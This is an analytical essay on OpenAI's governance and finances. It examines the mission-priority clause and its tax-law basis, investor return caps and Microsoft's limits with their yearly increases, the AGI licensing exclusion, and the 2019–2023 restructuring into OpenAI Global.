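Section 17-1101 of Delaware's partnership law lets partners change or remove these duties by agreement. The section also sets out a policy of giving the greatest possible effect to freedom of contract. Delaware courts expect partners who remove a fiduciary duty to do so in plain language, so there was good reason to state the point in a purple box on the first page.

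Courts use the remaining obligation of good faith and fair dealing to fill gaps in an agreement, not to override its express terms. An investor might be able to rely on this obligation if the board paid a director's friend $5 million and recorded the payment as research, but not if OpenAI spent its cash on safety work, which the agreement allowed.

Not For Private Gain argues that the duty to the mission depended on both the contract, which changed the for-profit's duties to match the Nonprofit's, and the Nonprofit's full control over how the for-profit was run. Either would have been much weaker alone. If investors had managed OpenAI LP, a duty to the Charter would have relied on their goodwill. If the directors had also owed loyalty to investors, they would have had a legal reason to compromise on the mission.

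Whoever has the power to amend a contract can agree to remove a duty it creates. A charity's purpose is harder to change. Chan Loui calls it "a binding commitment made to the public", and explains that a charity generally needs a court's permission to redirect assets already devoted to that purpose, with the attorney general taking part in the case. The clause in OpenAI LP's papers had no such protection of its own, so it was secure only as long as the Nonprofit's directors wanted to keep it or charity law required them to.

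### How much of it tax law required

OpenAI presented the priority clause as a choice it made for its mission, and did not mention tax in the announcement. But the Nonprofit also had to protect its tax exemption, and for this purpose tax law treats a partnership's activities as its partners' own. If OpenAI LP had operated mainly to enrich its investors, the IRS could have concluded that the Nonprofit no longer operated as a charity.

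In 1998, the IRS explained how it judges such ventures in Revenue Ruling 98-15. The ruling describes two imaginary charities that each own a hospital. Each charity puts its hospital into a company it shares with a for-profit business, and its only other major activity is then giving grants.

One charity appoints three of the new company's five directors. The company's governing documents require the directors to put community health ahead of the owners' financial interests. An independent firm manages the hospital on reasonable terms. The IRS concluded that this charity would keep its tax exemption.

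The other charity appoints three of the six directors, so it can block decisions but cannot make them alone. The governing documents do not put charitable purposes first, and a subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital. The charity would lose its tax exemption because it could not ensure that the company served the community ahead of private interests. The US Tax Court reasoned similarly in 1999 when it denied exemption to Redlands Surgical Services, a California charity that had given up effective control of a surgery center to its for-profit partners.

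OpenAI's terms closely resemble those of the charity that kept its exemption. The Nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP, and the contracts ranked the Nonprofit's mission above profit. The ruling also fit closely because OpenAI LP employed most of OpenAI's staff. If the partnership had been small, the Nonprofit could probably have accepted weaker terms without risking its exemption.

The voting rule also had a tax benefit. When a public charity pays an insider, the IRS presumes the amount is reasonable if directors without a conflict approved it, compared it with similar payments elsewhere and recorded their reasons. A charity also cannot transfer valuable property to investors for too little. According to OpenAI, the Nonprofit received a capped stake in the partnership for the assets it transferred in 2019, on top of its right to everything above the caps. The board had asked for an independent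 valuation, and OpenAI says the capped stake represented the assets' fair market value.

Some of the terms went further than the IRS ruling required. The IRS approved a venture in which the for-profit partner received uncapped returns in proportion to its investment. The ruling did not require OpenAI to promise in its charter to help a rival, or to tell investors to think of their money as a donation. OpenAI could also have promised to put charitable purposes first without saying it might never try to make a profit.

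OpenAI also stood to benefit from these promises. In its 2025 letter, it quoted a court brief in which former employees called the structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". Researchers who cared about the mission could join a laboratory with investors and still believe that the mission came first.

Once OpenAI chose to bring in investors through a partnership, nonprofit control and the basic priority of mission over profit were therefore close to a condition of tax exemption. The cap, the reference to the Charter and the donation warning were voluntary. The tax constraint depended on the partnership form, because tax law does not usually treat a corporation's activities as those of its shareholders. Much of the tax reason for the clause disappeared when OpenAI moved its business into a corporation in 2025.

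### A delayed product

Suppose that in 2021 OpenAI LP has finished an AI assistant for programmers and expects it to earn $100 million in its first year. Late tests show that the assistant sometimes writes code with security holes that are hard to notice. The safety team wants a year to fix the problem. Several investors want to launch immediately, and so do many employees, whose stakes depend on the partnership's success.

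Because the Nonprofit has control, the board can order the delay without the investors' consent, and the announced terms give them no right to overrule the board.

The duty to the Charter requires the directors to decide based on what would best serve the mission, but they could honestly decide either to launch or to wait. The Charter's promise to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity is a reason to wait. Its principle of technical leadership could be a reason to launch, especially if a less careful competitor has a similar product and OpenAI needs the revenue to keep up.

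Under the priority clause, the directors may not refuse the delay simply because investors would lose $100 million, but they may consider what the mission would lose if OpenAI had $100 million less to spend. The investors cannot claim the missing profit from OpenAI, because it was never obliged to make one. If OpenAI LP has $20 million in spare cash from other work, the board can spend it all on fixing the assistant.

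The voting rule probably excludes directors with financial stakes, because their interest in an early launch may conflict with the mission. If those directors are Brockman and Sutskever, the other six vote, including Altman, who has no equity but has promised the investors a product. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who decides whether a conflict exists. If the board treats delaying the launch as an ordinary engineering decision, Brockman and Sutskever can vote too.

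The 2019 terms gave OpenAI strong protection against investors who had already paid, but very little against those whose money it still needed. Suppose OpenAI LP will run out of money in eight months, and the investors refuse to join the next funding round unless the assistant launches on time. Refusing would not break the terms, because they never promised to invest again. The board could still delay the launch, but it might have to lay off researchers or give up a computer cluster. It could also use its right to update the "implementation" and offer new investors better terms.

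The conflict between the Charter and investor returns was also fairly remote when OpenAI wrote these terms. In March 2019 it said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to create a return only after it had built safe AGI. Because OpenAI had nothing to sell, it gave up little by promising not to put sales first.

### Reactions in 2019

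Vice criticized the arrangement, writing that OpenAI now existed "in part to enrich venture capitalist investors" and sarcastically calling the financial caps "extremely modest". It said it was unclear how OpenAI's technology would ever generate the promised returns. It also questioned the idea of AGI, which some experts considered a myth, and concluded that nobody had ever been able to rely on venture capitalists to improve humanity's situation.

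The machine learning researcher Irpan (2020) described the wider argument in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post he wrote the day after the announcement but published the following year. Many critics felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI as a laboratory without a company's incentives, and there were already plenty of AI companies. Some were already angry about GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced a month earlier, and accused OpenAI of using publicity to raise money.

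Supporters mostly thought that AGI might arrive fairly soon. They saw outside investment as a necessary evil, since a laboratory that couldn't afford enough computing power would have no influence over how others built AGI. Current and former employees who commented in public cautiously supported the plan after much internal discussion, although Irpan noted that people who disagreed were less likely to speak up.

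Irpan thought supporters and critics were arguing about the wrong thing. Supporters kept explaining OpenAI's reasoning, but in his view the critics already understood it and did not think OpenAI believed it. This also explains why people disagreed so much about the cap. If AGI was coming and would create enormous wealth, capping returns at 100 times the investment would send most of that wealth to the Nonprofit. If not, few investors would reach the cap, and OpenAI LP would work much like an ordinary startup.

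Irpan gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, but he was mildly in favor of the partnership. If AGI came soon, OpenAI would need the money, and he trusted a company that already had a safety team. If it did not, some investors would have paid for interesting research and lost money on a risk they understood. He also thought a for-profit company could care about catastrophic risks, because people can't make money if a catastrophe kills them.

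He took one of the critics' worries more seriously than his conclusion suggests. OpenAI had already changed from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company, and he asked what would stop it from going further. For example, directors with stakes might use their wealth to gain influence over the rest of the board, or the limit of 100 times might become 1,000. The voting rules partly addressed the concern about directors. On the limit, OpenAI had written only that "we expect this multiple to be lower for future rounds", a forecast that did not prevent it from raising the limit later.

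## What the cap on returns meant in money

In March 2019 OpenAI announced that first-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, the only cap it published at the time. It negotiated a separate limit with each investor and employee and kept most of them private. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's limit (Fortune, 2019). Microsoft had asked OpenAI to leave it out of the announcement, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Most of the figures became public through Musk's lawsuit.

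### Who got paid first

If the partnership made money and the board decided to pay some of it out, investors and employees received it first, each up to their own cap. The Nonprofit received what was left, known as the residual.

Take an investor who put in $10 million in the first round, with a limit of $1 billion. Khosla Ventures invested at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so at that price $10 million would buy a claim on roughly 1% of payouts. If OpenAI LP paid out $20 billion over its lifetime, the investor would get $200 million, or 20 times her money. She would reach her limit once total payouts reached $100 billion. If they went on to reach $300 billion, she would still have $1 billion, while an ordinary shareholder with 1% would have $3 billion. (In practice her 1% would shrink as OpenAI took on more investors, so she would reach the limit later.)

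The other $2 billion might go to other investors before the Nonprofit. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the partnership had to meet a combined cap before it shared residual returns with the Nonprofit, although OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "any excess returns" went there. Once one investor reached her limit, the money she no longer received would presumably help pay the others sooner.

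The Nonprofit also held a capped stake that did not depend on the residual. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said this stake was worth up to $6.08 billion under the 2023 agreement (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The stake represented intellectual property that the Nonprofit had contributed, valued at $60.8 million. The limit is exactly 100 times that value, so the Nonprofit apparently had the same multiple as the first-round investors.

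### Microsoft's limits

The court order gives Microsoft's limits for each of its three main investments.

| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

In 2019 OpenAI said it expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds. The multiple set at signing did fall, from 100 to 20 and then to 6, where it stayed in 2023. But because Microsoft invested much more money at the lower multiples, the most it could receive rose from $20 billion to $92 billion. Some accounts, such as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, describe a limit of 100 times the investment as if it applied to investors generally.

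Lower multiples made sense as the risk fell. If an investment either reaches its limit or returns nothing, a limit of 100 times lets an investor break even on average when the chance of success is 1 in 100. With a limit of 6 times, the chance must be 1 in 6. OpenAI had justified the first limit as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". By January 2023 it had released ChatGPT and the risk was much lower, although Microsoft could still have lost its money. At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the $92 billion, and Nadella replied that Molo should also write "zero" or "negative".

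In a July 2019 email quoted by the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling computing power through Azure, its cloud business, than from any capped return. The cap did not limit what Microsoft could earn as OpenAI's supplier.

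The filing that Heath quotes puts the limit on Microsoft's first investment at 2,000% of $1 billion, which matches the court's $20 billion. Heath gives the limit as $500 billion, but the filing does not support that. His number comes from a message that Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, sent Nadella in November 2018, after a dinner with Altman. Scott wrote that OpenAI's new structure offered returns "capped at $500B". He was describing the planned structure as a whole, eight months before Microsoft invested.

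Scott's number is hard to explain even as a total. According to GeekWire, he testified that he learned at the dinner that OpenAI was raising $500 million. With returns capped at 100 times their investment, investors in that round could have received at most $50 billion. To reach Scott's number, the caps for employees and later investors would have had to add another $450 billion, so he may have misunderstood the plan or written the wrong number.

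### The 20 percent yearly increase

Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft's newest limit started at $60 billion and, according to the court, would increase "by 20 percent annually starting in January 2025". The increases compound, so the limit after *n* increases is $60 billion × 1.2ⁿ.

After five yearly increases in the cap, Microsoft could receive about $149 billion on its $10 billion investment, or 15 times its money. After ten, it could receive about $372 billion, or 37 times. The seventh increase would raise the cap above the 20 times that Microsoft had accepted in 2019, and the sixteenth would raise it above the first round's 100 times. The multiple was lower when OpenAI signed the deal, as it had forecast, but the yearly increases would eventually have reversed the decline. Irpan had worried in 2019 that OpenAI might later raise the limit for investors, and in this deal OpenAI agreed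 to raise it automatically.

The court's wording is unclear about whether the first increase was due in January 2025 or January 2026, so the fifth would have come in either January 2029 or January 2030. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, so at most one increase took effect, which would have raised the limit to $72 billion.

The trial testimony also left some doubt about which limit would grow. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting the $92 billion return, with the 20% increase in a footnote, according to GeekWire. Luciano-Adams describes the increase as applying to the full $92 billion, on top of an adjustment for inflation. Four increases would bring that total to about $191 billion. If only the $60 billion grew, as the court described, the total would be about $156 billion.

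An investor has good reason to want a cap that rises over time, because a fixed cap is worth less the longer she waits. A return of six times the investment is about 20% a year over 10 years, but only about 9% a year over 20. With the increase, Microsoft could wait longer for its money without accepting a much lower yearly return.

Schizer testified that the increases would come out of the Nonprofit's residual share, because OpenAI would have to pay investors more before paying the Nonprofit. When the limit reached $149 billion, the next increase would add about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers said that Microsoft was due 49% of OpenAI's profits under the 2023 agreement. If so, and if the increase applied to the whole limit instead of just the unpaid part, OpenAI would have to distribute about $61 billion in a single year to keep the amount it still owed Microsoft from growing.

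### Dating the $250 billion total

In a deposition, a witness speaking for OpenAI said the combined cap was "north of $250 billion". The court quoted this in its account of the 2019 launch but gave no date for the total.

The total almost certainly dates from 2023 or later. It is close to Schizer's total of $275 billion for the 2023 agreement and to the $261 billion that Musk's lawyers said OpenAI would have to pay outside investors under it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites a similar estimate of about $272 billion by the financial columnist Matt Levine.

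A total of $250 billion also seems too high for 2019. Microsoft's limit was then $20 billion, so everyone else's limits would have had to total at least $230 billion. By Schizer's figures, the limits for everyone except Microsoft totaled about $183 billion in 2023. That combined limit would have had to fall by almost $50 billion while OpenAI was hiring more employees and giving them stakes.

In the 2023 figures, Microsoft also held only about a third of the capped claims. The Nonprofit held $6 billion, and employees and other investors held the other $177 billion. OpenAI did not announce a multiple for employees in 2019, so it is hard to tell how generous their caps were.

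### What the Nonprofit would have received

The Nonprofit's share depended on how much money OpenAI paid out. The table below uses Schizer's combined cap of $275 billion, which includes $6.08 billion for the Nonprofit. It assumes that OpenAI divides every payout in proportion to the limits until all of them are met, then gives the rest to the Nonprofit. The last column applies ten yearly increases to Microsoft's $60 billion limit and leaves the other limits unchanged, which raises the combined cap to about $587 billion.

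| Total paid out over OpenAI's lifetime | Nonprofit's share under the original 2023 limits | Nonprofit's share after ten increases |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.2 billion (2%) | $1 billion (1%) |
| $500 billion | $231 billion (46%) | $5 billion (1%) |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion (95%) | $4.42 trillion (88%) |

These totals are payouts, not OpenAI's valuation. A company can be worth $500 billion because investors expect large profits, even if it has never paid out anything.

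The yearly increase matters most in the middle row, where OpenAI is extremely successful but does not transform the economy. It reduces the Nonprofit's share there from almost half to about 1%. At $5 trillion, the Nonprofit still gets most of the money. If the increase applied to every limit except the Nonprofit's own, the combined cap after ten years would be about $1.67 trillion, leaving about two thirds of the total for the Nonprofit.

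### Was the cap too high to matter?

The case for the cap depends on outcomes like the one in the last row. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, points to Brockman's 2019 claim that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to construct a scenario in which OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would get less than 1% of that and the Nonprofit would get the overwhelming majority. OpenAI designed the cap with such outcomes in mind, fanciful as they sound. Altman had said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that could ever be reached from here, and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have it.

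Critics thought the Nonprofit would probably never receive the profits above the cap. OpenAI would first have to pay out $275 billion, about 14 times Alphabet's 2016 profit. Until then, investors and employees would get about 98 cents of every dollar, so the cap did little to protect OpenAI's mission from commercial pressure.

Schizer also thought the split was unfair to the Nonprofit. Microsoft could receive about 15 times as much as the Nonprofit's capped stake, and he asked whether Microsoft's contribution was that much more important. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, disagreed that the split was unfair. According to Local News Matters, he said that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them.

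Schizer's comparison is weaker than it sounds. It leaves out the residual, which was the Nonprofit's main financial claim. Microsoft also invested about 214 times the $60.8 million credited to the Nonprofit, so the Nonprofit had a much better multiple. But $60.8 million looks low for almost all the intellectual property of a laboratory that Khosla Ventures valued at $1 billion, even though Khosla was also paying for the staff and their future work. If the property was worth $300 million, the same multiple would have given the Nonprofit a capped stake of $30 billion. The larger stake would have mattered most if OpenAI was only moderately successful and there was no residual.

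The Nonprofit's residual could be valuable even though critics were probably right that OpenAI was unlikely, at least in 2019, to reach the combined cap. A small chance of an enormous payout can be worth more than a large chance of a modest one. Suppose there were a 90% chance that OpenAI paid out $100 billion and a 10% chance that it paid out $5 trillion. Under the original 2023 limits, the Nonprofit would get almost nothing nine times out of ten, but its expected payout would be about $475 billion of an expected total of $590 billion, or 80%. If the chance of the $5 trillion outcome were 1 in 1,000, the Nonprofit's share of the expected total would fall to about 7%.

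Investors' objections to the cap are some evidence that they took it seriously. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published in May 2025, Lovely argued that they would not have objected if they thought OpenAI would never reach it. Altman explained the cap's removal differently, writing that the capped structure had made sense when one company might dominate AGI but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies", and that ordinary stock was simpler. Competition is a weak reason for removing a cap, because it makes enormous profits for any one company less likely and so reduces what the cap would cost investors. Simplicity is a better reason, since new investors had to value their stakes alongside many others with different limits, some of which grew every year.

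Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who opposed the restructuring, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really hurt OpenAI's ability to raise money. He may have been right about the first round, but later investors had lower caps and paid much higher prices.

By 2025, the earliest investors could also expect the cap to reduce their returns. Khosla Ventures had invested $50 million, which bought about 5% of OpenAI at the first-round valuation, and its returns were capped at $5 billion. Investors were now valuing OpenAI at $500 billion, a figure that came up in Altman's deposition. Without a cap, Khosla's stake would have been worth more than $5 billion even if new investors had diluted it to just over 1%, though OpenAI had not paid out that money.

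After the October 2025 recapitalization, the Nonprofit held about 26% of the company in ordinary shares, and its share of any payout no longer depended on a cap. Ignoring later dilution and any extra shares it might receive, the Nonprofit would get more than under the original 2023 limits if OpenAI paid out less than about $363 billion in total. With larger payouts it would get less, and at $5 trillion the difference would be about $3.4 trillion.

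## Microsoft's investment and the changes to the partnership, 2019 to 2023

After March 2019, the Nonprofit kept control of OpenAI's work but did very little of it. OpenAI moved all its employees to the for-profit side, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the Nonprofit had developed, according to testimony quoted in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that OpenAI LP employed "most of our staff", but it did not mention a transfer of intellectual property. The judge also saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer.

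The Nonprofit's revenue fell from $49.97 million in 2018 to $44,485 in 2022, a figure OpenAI confirmed in its 2025 counterclaims. Musk's complaint cited reports that OpenAI as a whole took in $1.6 billion in 2023. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged at the 2026 trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the Nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants it had made and no research or open-source technology it had produced. The Nonprofit had done plenty of research before 2019, so his answer mostly shows how little the charity mattered to Microsoft, its largest business partner.

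### What the Nonprofit still controlled

The Nonprofit's main remaining power came from owning OpenAI GP LLC, the small company that managed OpenAI LP. This ownership let the board choose the chief executive, approve or reject deals and decide whether to pay investors.

OpenAI's board was in a position similar to that of a charity that has moved its hospital into a separate company. The charity can appoint and dismiss the company's manager, but it owns no beds and employs no nurses. If the manager wants to turn the hospital into a cosmetic surgery clinic, the charity can replace him. If the nurses then leave with him, the charity still controls the hospital but has no nurses to run it. OpenAI's board presumably also relied on OpenAI LP's staff for most of what it knew about the technology.

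Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, argued that control can still be worth a lot of money in a letter asking California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI. Buyers usually pay extra for the power to run a company, an amount known as a control premium. Public Citizen thought the premium for OpenAI should be unusually large because a buyer could redirect the whole business toward profit. By comparison, the Nonprofit reported assets of only about $18.5 million.

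In the same letter, Public Citizen argued that the for-profit might already control the Nonprofit, mainly because Altman had returned as chief executive in November 2023. The two arguments partly conflict, since a buyer would pay less for control that the owner cannot use. But the legal right to control the for-profit would be worth more to a buyer with the support of staff and investors than it was to the Nonprofit.

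### The July 2019 agreement

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP in return for a limited partner's interest. It also signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement with OpenAI LP and the Nonprofit. Under this agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and would be the only supplier of cloud computing to both organizations.

In return, Microsoft received an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for one year. OpenAI could not open-source the model during that year.

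In its counterclaims, OpenAI later denied that Microsoft had extracted an exclusive right to supply its computing power. It described an agreement dated 2 July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and said that Microsoft "is not OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider". But when it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider", and the court listed exclusive supply among the undisputed facts. OpenAI's statement that Microsoft "is not" its exclusive provider could be accurate for 2025 if the companies had loosened the arrangement by then.

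The ban on open source was a small change to OpenAI's commitments. The Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation had let OpenAI decide when to open source its technology, and OpenAI gave up that discretion for one model for one year. It had never planned to publish everything. In January 2016, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. But the Charter had given safety and security as the reasons for publishing less, while this restriction protected Microsoft's commercial advantage.

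Both OpenAI organizations also assured Microsoft that the agreements would not breach their obligations to any third party. OpenAI repeated this assurance in 2021 and 2023. An investor in a deal with a charity has good reason to ask for it, because someone might later challenge the deal if it conflicts with the charity's duties. OpenAI could probably give the assurance without deciding whether the deal served the mission, since the Charter gives outside parties no contractual rights.

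### How the partnership grew

Microsoft and OpenAI amended the collaboration agreement each time Microsoft made another large investment.

| Date | What Microsoft would supply | What Microsoft received |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A supercomputer and all of OpenAI's cloud computing | A one-year exclusive license to commercialize one model |
| March 2021 | More supercomputing capacity | Broader rights to commercialize the resulting intellectual property |
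| January 2023 | More supercomputing capacity | Further intellectual property rights, including a license to technology that fell short of AGI |

Nadella testified that Microsoft let OpenAI keep the right to commercialize its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive license (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He also said the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Musk's lawyers challenged this distinction between access and control. They could point to notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives, which include the phrase "we are effectively owning". The phrase has no object, but the court presumed it was OpenAI.

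Nadella was probably right about the contracts, since nothing in the terms that the court described let Microsoft order OpenAI to release a product or cancel a safety project. But Microsoft still had influence because it was OpenAI's largest investor and, by agreement, its only supplier of computing power, and OpenAI's next model would need more money and computing power.

Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. It could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it took scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Nadella called the decision a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system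 for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

This fear helps explain why Microsoft kept asking for broader rights. As it came to rely more on OpenAI's research, it had a greater need to be able to continue without OpenAI. Each time OpenAI got more computing power from Microsoft, the Nonprofit therefore gave up more control over who could use the technology.

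### The AGI exclusion

Microsoft would have no license to AGI if OpenAI built it. In July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and the January 2023 license also covered only pre-AGI technology.

The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition matches the Charter's almost word for word. OpenAI had therefore turned a phrase from a public statement of principles into a limit on what its largest investor could buy, which was a stronger protection than the Charter alone.

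But somebody had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in his history of the exclusion. Musk alleged that the 2023 license left the decision to the Nonprofit's board, and that Microsoft had unlimited access because the board had never declared AGI. OpenAI denied the allegation as Musk had worded it, but confirmed that the license covered only pre-AGI technology. In a 2023 public description of its structure, OpenAI had itself written that the board would determine when the company had attained AGI.

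If the board decided that a new model met the definition of AGI, Microsoft would have a strong reason to object, because it has paid billions of dollars for access to OpenAI's best technology. It could argue that the model cannot do "most economically valuable work" because it cannot repair a roof or care for a patient. OpenAI would also still need Microsoft's computers to run the model, so a director who believed it was AGI might put off saying so until OpenAI had found another supplier.

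OpenAI's managers could also be tempted to declare AGI too early, since they could then sell the new model without sharing it with Microsoft. The exclusion gave the Nonprofit a valuable power, but the directors would have had to use it during a commercial dispute. The exclusion also did not limit the products that OpenAI and Microsoft sold before AGI, which included everything they sold in these years.

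### From "not commercial products" to ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, it was focusing on new technologies, "not commercial products". Four months later, in the post about Microsoft's investment, Brockman wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". Licensing technology to Microsoft was supposed to bring in money without that change.

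OpenAI released its first commercial product less than eleven months later, in June 2020. It was an application programming interface, or API, which let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive text back. Customers never received the models themselves. Early users included Reddit and the study website Quizlet. Fortune (2020) warned that OpenAI risked its reputation among AI researchers, who might accuse it of "selling out".

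In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3, its most powerful language model, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. This was probably the one-year exclusive license from the 2019 agreement, although OpenAI did not call it exclusive in the announcement. OpenAI said the license would not affect customers who used GPT-3 through the API. Musk responded that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

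Musk later argued in his complaint that the license also broke the Charter's commitment to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI rejected the claim. The license favored one very large company, but the accusation is hard to prove because "unduly" is vague and anyone OpenAI approved could still build products with GPT-3.

In August 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turns ordinary language into computer code. GitHub, a coding website that Microsoft owned, built it into an assistant called Copilot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By April 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT for free every week.

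OpenAI argued that these products served its mission. When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) wrote that commercial products were one way "to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". It also expected to learn from customers what goes wrong when people use powerful AI, and to apply those lessons to later systems. OpenAI now calls this approach "iterative deployment" and argues that it provides information nobody can get in a laboratory.

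OpenAI also gave three reasons for not publishing the models. It said that selling access paid for research, safety and policy work, that most small companies could not afford to run such large models themselves, and that it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back a published model. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and promised to end access for uses such as harassment and spam.

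The argument about misuse is fairly strong. OpenAI had worried about disinformation when it announced GPT-2, and an API gave it a practical way to act on this. The argument about learning is also reasonable, but it does not explain why OpenAI had to charge money or expand so quickly. OpenAI already gave some academic researchers access to study misuse, and could have learned a lot from a larger program of that kind.

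The main justification for selling products is therefore that they help pay for OpenAI's work. Its costs were rising as fast as its founders had predicted, and it says that training GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3. But this argument could justify almost any profitable product, because OpenAI could always use more computing power. OpenAI had also said in March 2019 that it hoped to build safe AGI and then find a way to make money, whereas it was now making money in order to build AGI.

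None of this broke the 2019 terms, and OpenAI did not have to amend its agreement with investors to change its daily work. It had introduced its focus on research with the words "Today, we believe", which described its plans without promising to keep them. The priority clause did not restrict products either.

### The 2022 plan to remove the Nonprofit

In February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new structure. He wrote that the plans would address problems caused by "our unusual structure", in which a nonprofit controlled the business, as OpenAI became "a more commercial effort". One objective, which the court quoted from a related document, was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

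Under US tax law, a charity must serve the public, and any benefit to private parties has to be incidental. This rule is broader than the ban on paying a charity's earnings to insiders, because it also covers outsiders such as investors and business partners. Suppose a medical charity develops a cancer drug and sells one company the exclusive rights for far less than they are worth. Even if no director took any money, the IRS could conclude that the charity was operating for the company's benefit and revoke its tax exemption.

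OpenAI had more reason to worry about this in 2022 than in 2019, because tax law treated the partnership's activities as the Nonprofit's own, and by then they included selling software and licensing technology to Microsoft.

The proposed solution was for the Nonprofit to give up control, even though control had helped protect its tax exemption in 2019. Control also made the Nonprofit responsible for a business that was becoming less charitable, and it could largely avoid that responsibility by holding only a passive stake in a corporation. Giving up control of a partnership could have made the tax problem worse, so the plan presumably also involved changing OpenAI's legal form.

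OpenAI could have reduced the same risk by making its business less commercial, for example by giving Microsoft narrower rights. That would have been closer to the spirit of the priority clause, but would have made raising money harder. The objective the court quoted would instead have made the charity less responsible for the business. The court did not describe the rest of the plan, which may have included other protections for the mission.

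OpenAI was discussing removing the Nonprofit nine months before it released ChatGPT and almost a year before Microsoft's $10 billion investment, so its later attempts to restructure cannot have been only a reaction to ChatGPT's unexpected success. The pressure to restructure came from putting a charity in control of a commercial business, and OpenAI had noticed it while that business was still fairly small.

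### From OpenAI LP to OpenAI Global, LLC

OpenAI kept the Nonprofit in control in 2023 but restructured the companies below it. It had formed OpenAI Global, LLC on 28 December 2022 as the new vehicle for investors. On 23 January 2023, the day it extended its agreement with Microsoft, it converted OpenAI LP into a limited liability company called OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI LP therefore continued under a new name, but investors now held their interests in a company above it.

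| Company | Place in the new structure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GP LLC | Belonged to the Nonprofit and managed both OpenAI Global and OpenAI OpCo |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Received Microsoft's $10 billion and owned at least part of OpenAI OpCo |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Continued the business of OpenAI LP |
| OAI Corporation | Was the only member of OpenAI Global apart from Microsoft |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owned OAI Corporation |
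| Aestas, LLC | Held employees' interests and was a member of OpenAI Holdings |

Microsoft held its interest in OpenAI Global directly, while employees held theirs through Aestas and the two companies above it. The Nonprofit's formal power hardly changed, because it had acted through OpenAI GP, the general partner of OpenAI LP, and OpenAI GP now managed OpenAI Global.

The move could still have ended the priority clause, which existed only in contracts and had to be written into the new companies' operating agreements. OpenAI kept it at the top of OpenAI Global's agreement, together with the donation warning, even though ChatGPT was growing rapidly and Microsoft was ready to invest $10 billion, which made it a convenient time to drop the clause.

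### The clause in April 2023

OpenAI also kept the priority clause on the first page of the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, less than three months after Microsoft's investment.

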